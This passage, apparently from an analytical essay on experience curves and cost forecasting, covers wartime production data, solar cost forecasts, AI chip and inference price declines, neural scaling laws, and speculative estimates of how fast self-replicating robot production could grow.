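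The illusion of learning can appear even if buyers don't respond to price. If sales grew by 3% a year regardless of price, cumulative production would take 23 years to double and the apparent learning rate would be almost 70%. An analyst who leaves out any outside trend in cost will count it as learning.

The same effect can exaggerate real learning. If the true exponent is 0.2 (a learning rate of 13%), outside factors cut costs by a further 2% a year, the elasticity is 1 and background growth is 5%, the measured exponent is 0.43. The apparent learning rate is then 26%, twice the true one.

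Forecasts can still be accurate despite these errors, because the spurious line will keep predicting cost as long as the outside trend and the growth of demand continue. But the errors make the line a bad guide to policy. A government that used subsidies to double production of the first product would expect a 35% cut in cost, but the extra production would not reduce cost at all. Nordhaus adds that energy models designed to find the cheapest plan will favour the technologies whose learning rates are most overestimated.

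The obvious remedy, adding a time trend to the regression, often fails because experience and time move together so closely that the estimates become unstable. Nordhaus's law performed poorly in the hindcasts for the same reason. Researchers needed a period in which production did not grow exponentially and changed for reasons unrelated to cost.

### The war as an experiment

American military production in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. Demand depended far more on battlefield needs than on prices, and output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used this period to separate the effect of experience from a time trend, and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to each.

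Ford's output of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. This fits poorly with Goddard's hypothesis. At the B-17 plant Mishina studied, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when production slowed. But across their data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that the rate of output had almost no effect once they had accounted for experience and time.

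They used three datasets. The learning rates below follow from the coefficients in the 2020 version of the study.

| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

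The result partly resolves the problem Nordhaus raised. Experience did matter, but leaving out time inflated its estimated effect in every dataset, most clearly where the data covered total cost or price instead of labour alone. If experience likewise accounted for half of the exponent for a modern product with an apparent learning rate of 20%, the rate to use when assessing a subsidy would be about 11%. Three extra doublings of cumulative production would then cut the cost to 72% of its starting level instead of 51%.

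"About half" is a rough figure. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of experience disappears if each branch is given its own time trend. The estimates also depend on the factories' prewar output, which the study had to approximate, and other plausible assumptions raise the trend's share to as much as 70%. In the labour data the trend exceeds 25% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress, so it probably includes wartime investment in machinery. For some products, experience had almost no effect. Wartime factories also mostly repeated fixed designs, whereas makers of solar panels or chips keep changing theirs.

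### Forecasts of solar costs

Solar power has been the main test of these methods outside the historical datasets. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues used the record from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from residential solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time, so the 2030 range runs from less than a tenth of that price to more than double it. The range shows only the expected size of the error, so a result outside it would not be very surprising.

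Farmer and Lafond made this solar forecast with Moore's law, so it tests whether a trend continued. It can't show whether installing panels made them cheaper. The forecast also has to be compared with the cost of electricity from residential systems, before subsidies and adjusted for inflation. Figures for large solar plants would make it look better than it was, because those plants produced electricity for about two-thirds of the residential cost. Module prices are also unsuitable because, as Farmer and Lafond note, the other costs of a solar system had not fallen as fast.

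Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules. It had fallen from $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, dropping by about 10% a year since 1980. If that rate continued, the price would be about 15 cents a watt in 2030. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later made almost the same forecast with Wright's law by assuming that cumulative production would keep growing at 32% a year, although most experts expected deployment to slow.

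Cost forecasts for energy technologies have often been too pessimistic. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues compared expert surveys with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, and all the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite across 53 technologies, where forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long horizons, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply.

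*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used forecasts of this kind to compare three futures for the world's energy system. It concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The case for moving quickly depends partly on whether building more solar panels and batteries is what makes them cheaper. If their costs fell with time alone, as Moore's law assumes, they would get cheaper on the same schedule even if everyone waited.

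Both laws could also fail if costs approach a floor set by materials or by parts that don't improve. Baumgärtner forecast the components of solar and wind costs separately and found that solar would probably keep getting cheaper, but wind might soon reach its floor.

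## Forecasting the cost of AI chips, AI inference and robots, 2022 to 2026

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) costs usually plot them against time, because the price records are short and the quantity records are mostly missing. Forecasters of solar costs had decades of records of both.

### Chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose value is usually measured by price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that price-performance had doubled every 2.46 years, or grown 33% a year, across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that progress has been faster since 2023, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar rises 3.3-fold in three years, compared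 with 2.3-fold at the older rate.

Some of the gap comes from what each study counted. The first gave every GPU model equal weight, including cards for video games, while the second averaged over what buyers spent on AI chips. The recent gains have also been uneven, jumping as buyers moved to each new generation of chips, so a trend fitted to these few years depends heavily on the years chosen as its start and end.

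An experience curve for chips also needs a unit, such as the chip or the operation per second. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, so the cost per operation per second has fallen by a factor of about 37. A forecaster who uses this measure of cost should also measure cumulative production in operations per second. Epoch AI has the quarterly sales figures needed for this, but only from 2023.

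Prices also rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that renting Nvidia's H100 chip had become 40% more expensive as demand for AI models soared. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median rental price of the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of the increase is probably due to a change in which chips providers listed. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power, cites forecasts that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026. It also cites news reports of 15 to 17% price increases on Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027.

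A 16% increase cancels about four and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so it would not end the long decline. But an analyst who fitted a curve to rental prices in 2026 might find a negative learning rate because demand had grown faster than supply, even though chipmaking had not got worse.

### Years or investment?

In late 2025, forum users disputed whether progress in semiconductors depends on the passage of time or on the money spent on it. The dispute began under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research. The model makes progress depend on inputs such as computing power and research labour, so progress slows when those inputs grow more slowly. A critic thought that a straight line against time would predict better, unless investment stopped or AI itself greatly sped up research. The critic argued that someone who in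 1990 had forecast semiconductor progress from inputs would have done badly.

The evidence was a few rough fits to data ending in 2010. Moore's law fitted poorly against the industry's revenue and investment. It fitted notably better against cumulative investment, and slightly better still against time. Lagging investment by three years made no important difference. The critic conceded that cumulative investment would probably have predicted the later slowdown better than time, but only because firms invested less once Moore's law was failing, which would be reverse causality.

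Another participant replied that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate slowdown should at least bend it. This is a good objection, and the fits don't resolve it. As long as investment grows steadily, time and cumulative investment will fit the data almost equally well, for the reason Sahal gave, so a slightly better fit for time is weak evidence that time is the better predictor. Neither side tested Wright's law directly, because the law relates cost to cumulative production, and money spent on research adds to investment without producing any chips.

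### What the inference studies hold fixed

Running a trained model is called inference, and providers charge for it by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. Estimates of how fast inference gets cheaper range from 7% a year to 13-fold a year, largely because the studies hold different things fixed.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Providers rarely cut an existing model's price. They release a better model at a similar price, and an index that follows each model separately misses the improvement. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and calculated the price of a fixed level of capability. This quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10 to 59%). The average posted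 price rose slightly, so the entire fall came from better models.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured the cost of reaching a given score on a test of science, mathematics or programming. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by the price per token. Among the best-value models, this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The programming estimate rests on only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

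Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a science test at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

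| Study | What it holds fixed | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu | Capability, priced per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, priced per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80 to 90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Test score, priced per question | 2023 to 2026 | 92% |

### Why the estimates differ

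The last two studies follow the cheapest or best-value models, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, but that difference explains only part of the gap. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by 37% a year at one level and 57% at a higher one, both far below 92%.

The cost of AI inference falls fastest for performance levels that models have only recently reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9- to 900-fold a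 year, depending on the performance level.

This slowdown makes early trends risky to extrapolate. If the annual rate of decline slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the cost falls about 350-fold in total. A forecaster who assumed the initial rate would last would have predicted a fall of more than 5,600-fold, and a cost too low by a factor of 16.

The estimated rate of decline depends on the choice of months too. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the study gave a yearly fall of 52% because it included August 2026, when the source of the prices changed. The rate also depends on how capability is measured. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced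 the yearly fall from 40% to 29%. Zhu concludes that the rate describes the months studied and does not support a forecast of later ones.

Falling margins account for some of the decline. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, so competition should keep its price close to cost. On the science test, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for shrinking margins. On the mathematics test, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7, which leaves a factor of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall for open models by the gain from cheaper hardware and attributed the remainder, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Using the newer figure of 49% for chips barely changes that result. However, the result applies only to the best-value models, and across all open models there is no clear algorithmic gain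 on the science test.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found signs of competition, with prices falling faster after May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war. In the same study, prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models but followed no steady trend among flagship models. That result is partly due to the study's definition of a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million tokens, because a model whose price falls below that threshold is no longer counted as a flagship.

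Investors may also be subsidizing prices, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out. Suppose a provider's cost falls from $1.00 to $0.50 while its price goes from twice the cost to 20% below it. The price falls by 80%, from $2.00 to $0.40, although the cost has only halved. The rest of the price cut comes from a lower margin, which the provider can't keep reducing.

The average price customers pay also depends on which models they choose. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the spending platform Ramp in which American businesses' average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Providers had cut prices, but customers had also switched to simpler models. The figures are compatible with Zhu's flat index for early 2026, since much of the fall came after the beginning of August.

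None of these numbers measures the cost of finished work. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers argued that this cost also includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and would fall much more slowly. Zhu tried to estimate a quality-adjusted price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it was rising or falling. Customers who always want the best model may even pay more, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

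### The missing production data

All of these studies plot price against time, not cumulative production, so even a steep decline can't confirm an experience curve. For inference, the obvious measure of cumulative production is the total number of tokens that providers have served, but there seems to be no public record of it for the whole market. Zhu had usage data for only 56 models in 2025, all from one marketplace.

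Without that total, almost any learning rate is possible. If cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year while cost falls 13-fold, the exponent w is log 13 / log 10 = 1.11, and the learning rate is 1 - 2^(-1.11), or 54%. If tokens grow only fourfold, the learning rate is 72%. Both growth rates are hypothetical. The table repeats the calculation for slower falls in price.

| Yearly fall in price | Learning rate if cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year | If they grow fourfold |
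|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 54% | 72% |
| 5-fold | 38% | 55% |
| 40% | 14% | 23% |

The lowest of these rates would be ordinary for a manufactured product, and the highest extraordinary. The choice also affects forecasts. Suppose tokens have been growing tenfold a year and growth then slows to fourfold. With w = 1.11, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall less than fivefold in the next year, while the time trend still predicts a 13-fold fall.

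Even a good record of tokens served might not show how much companies learn from production, because much of the saving comes from research. Du describes a DeepSeek model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing required about 18-fold. A company could copy that design without having served a customer. DeepSeek entered the price war at $0.14 per million tokens when OpenAI was charging $5 for GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o was more capable and prices can differ from costs. Still, a newcomer could hardly have charged so little if savings came mainly from experience serving tokens, unless that experience passes easily between firms.

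*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecast at the centre of the forum dispute, treats software progress as the result of research effort, which depends on experiments and on researchers' skill in choosing them. Further gains take ever more effort. One commenter supported this by citing a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which training times have fallen as a power of the number of attempts, regardless of when the attempts were made. But the data seem to include only record-breaking attempts, so they leave out the effort that went into failures. Production could still help indirectly, because sales pay for research and engineers can see from large-scale use where they are wasting computing power.

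### Scaling laws

AI researchers already use a power law that looks much like Wright's. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its developers train it with more resources. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the usual form as

F = E + A/M^a + B/D^b,

where F is the error, M is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. A, B, a and b are constants. Above the floor E, each doubling of the data cuts the part of the error that depends on data by the same percentage.

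Wright's law describes how the cost of a product changes over an industry's whole history, while a scaling law describes how the error of one model depends on what went into training it. A scaling law can predict how much a model will improve with more resources, but not whether those resources will get cheaper. The evidence for scaling laws is also stronger. Researchers cannot rerun an industry's history with a different level of production, but developers can train a series of models with different amounts of data and compare the results, so reverse causality is not a concern.

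Novikov shows how such a curve can arise for a learner that masters every situation the first time it occurs. If all situations are equally common, the unmastered share falls exponentially with experience. If a few are common and many are rare, with the frequency of the k-th most common proportional to k^(-(1+β)), the unmastered share falls as a power of experience, with exponent β/(1+β). For β = 0.5 the exponent is one-third, so each doubling of experience removes about 21% of what remains, close to the 20% reduction on Wright's 80% curve. Novikov derives curves of the same shape from two other mechanisms, so the resemblance is not evidence that factories and neural networks learn in the same way.

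### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) applies experience curves to the more speculative question of how fast robot production could accelerate once robots can build robots without human labour. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones each year, so their growth rate doubles. The estimate therefore depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost.

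The research group Forethought, in what it calls a rough note, found no trustworthy data for robots. It used a figure from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Forethought's figures for other sectors come from Nagy and colleagues and from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues. The table adds the equivalent learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate | Source |
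|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Bloom and colleagues |
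| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest |

From these figures Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

The rows from Bloom and colleagues probably don't belong in the table, because they appear to measure research effort instead of units made. The Moore's law row is fairly clear evidence of this. If cost halves every two years and each halving takes only 0.2 doublings of cumulative production, then cumulative production is growing by just 7% a year, which is plausible for a research workforce but far too slow for chips. Cost would also fall by 97% per doubling, whereas semiconductor prices in BCG's data fell by about 25%. Removing these rows would not overturn the estimate, but the remaining rows go up to 10 doublings, so a range of one to five leaves out the technologies whose costs fall most slowly with production.

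Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling of self-building robots would take about a year, partly because American factories produce goods each year worth about half their physical capital. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. If the first doubling takes a year and costs never fall, a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, takes ten years. It takes 5.8 years if cost halves every five doublings, 4.4 years if it halves every three, and two years if it halves every doubling. The total time varies by a factor of about three across Forethought's range of learning rates, and an error in the first doubling time would change it in direct proportion.

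These figures hold only if production causes the whole fall in cost. If only half of the exponent came from experience, as in the wartime data, the same fall would take six doublings instead of three, and 6.3 years instead of 4.4, ignoring any improvement that came with time alone.

Forethought also extends the curve by 30 doublings, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, its estimate of how many the Earth could power. In its middle case, the number of robots would by then be doubling within hours. Forethought warns that factories, machines or infrastructure with a slower learning rate could hold back the rest, as Asher's objection to the aircraft curves would suggest.

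In an online discussion of the estimate, one participant objected that superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot than people do, so its experience curve should be steeper. The reply was that learning more from each robot gives a one-time gain. If AI learns ten times as much from every unit, x in Wright's law becomes 10x, and cost becomes B (10x)^(-w) = 10^(-w) × B x^(-w). With an exponent of one-third, cost is 54% lower at every level of production, but each doubling of production still cuts it by 21%. The curve would be steeper only if AI's learning advantage per unit kept growing, from tenfold to a thousandfold and beyond.

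The objector thought this could happen. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Both agreed that the gap could become extreme if people reached a limit that AI did not, but disagreed about whether that counts as a steeper curve.

The objector also predicted that data would show different slopes for different car companies. The wartime shipyards that Searle studied offer some support, since their learning rates varied more between yards than between types of ship. But the defender of the estimate argued that firms that start with different levels of skill can show different slopes for a while and still converge over a longer run. The wartime programmes ended too soon to show whether the shipyards would have converged.
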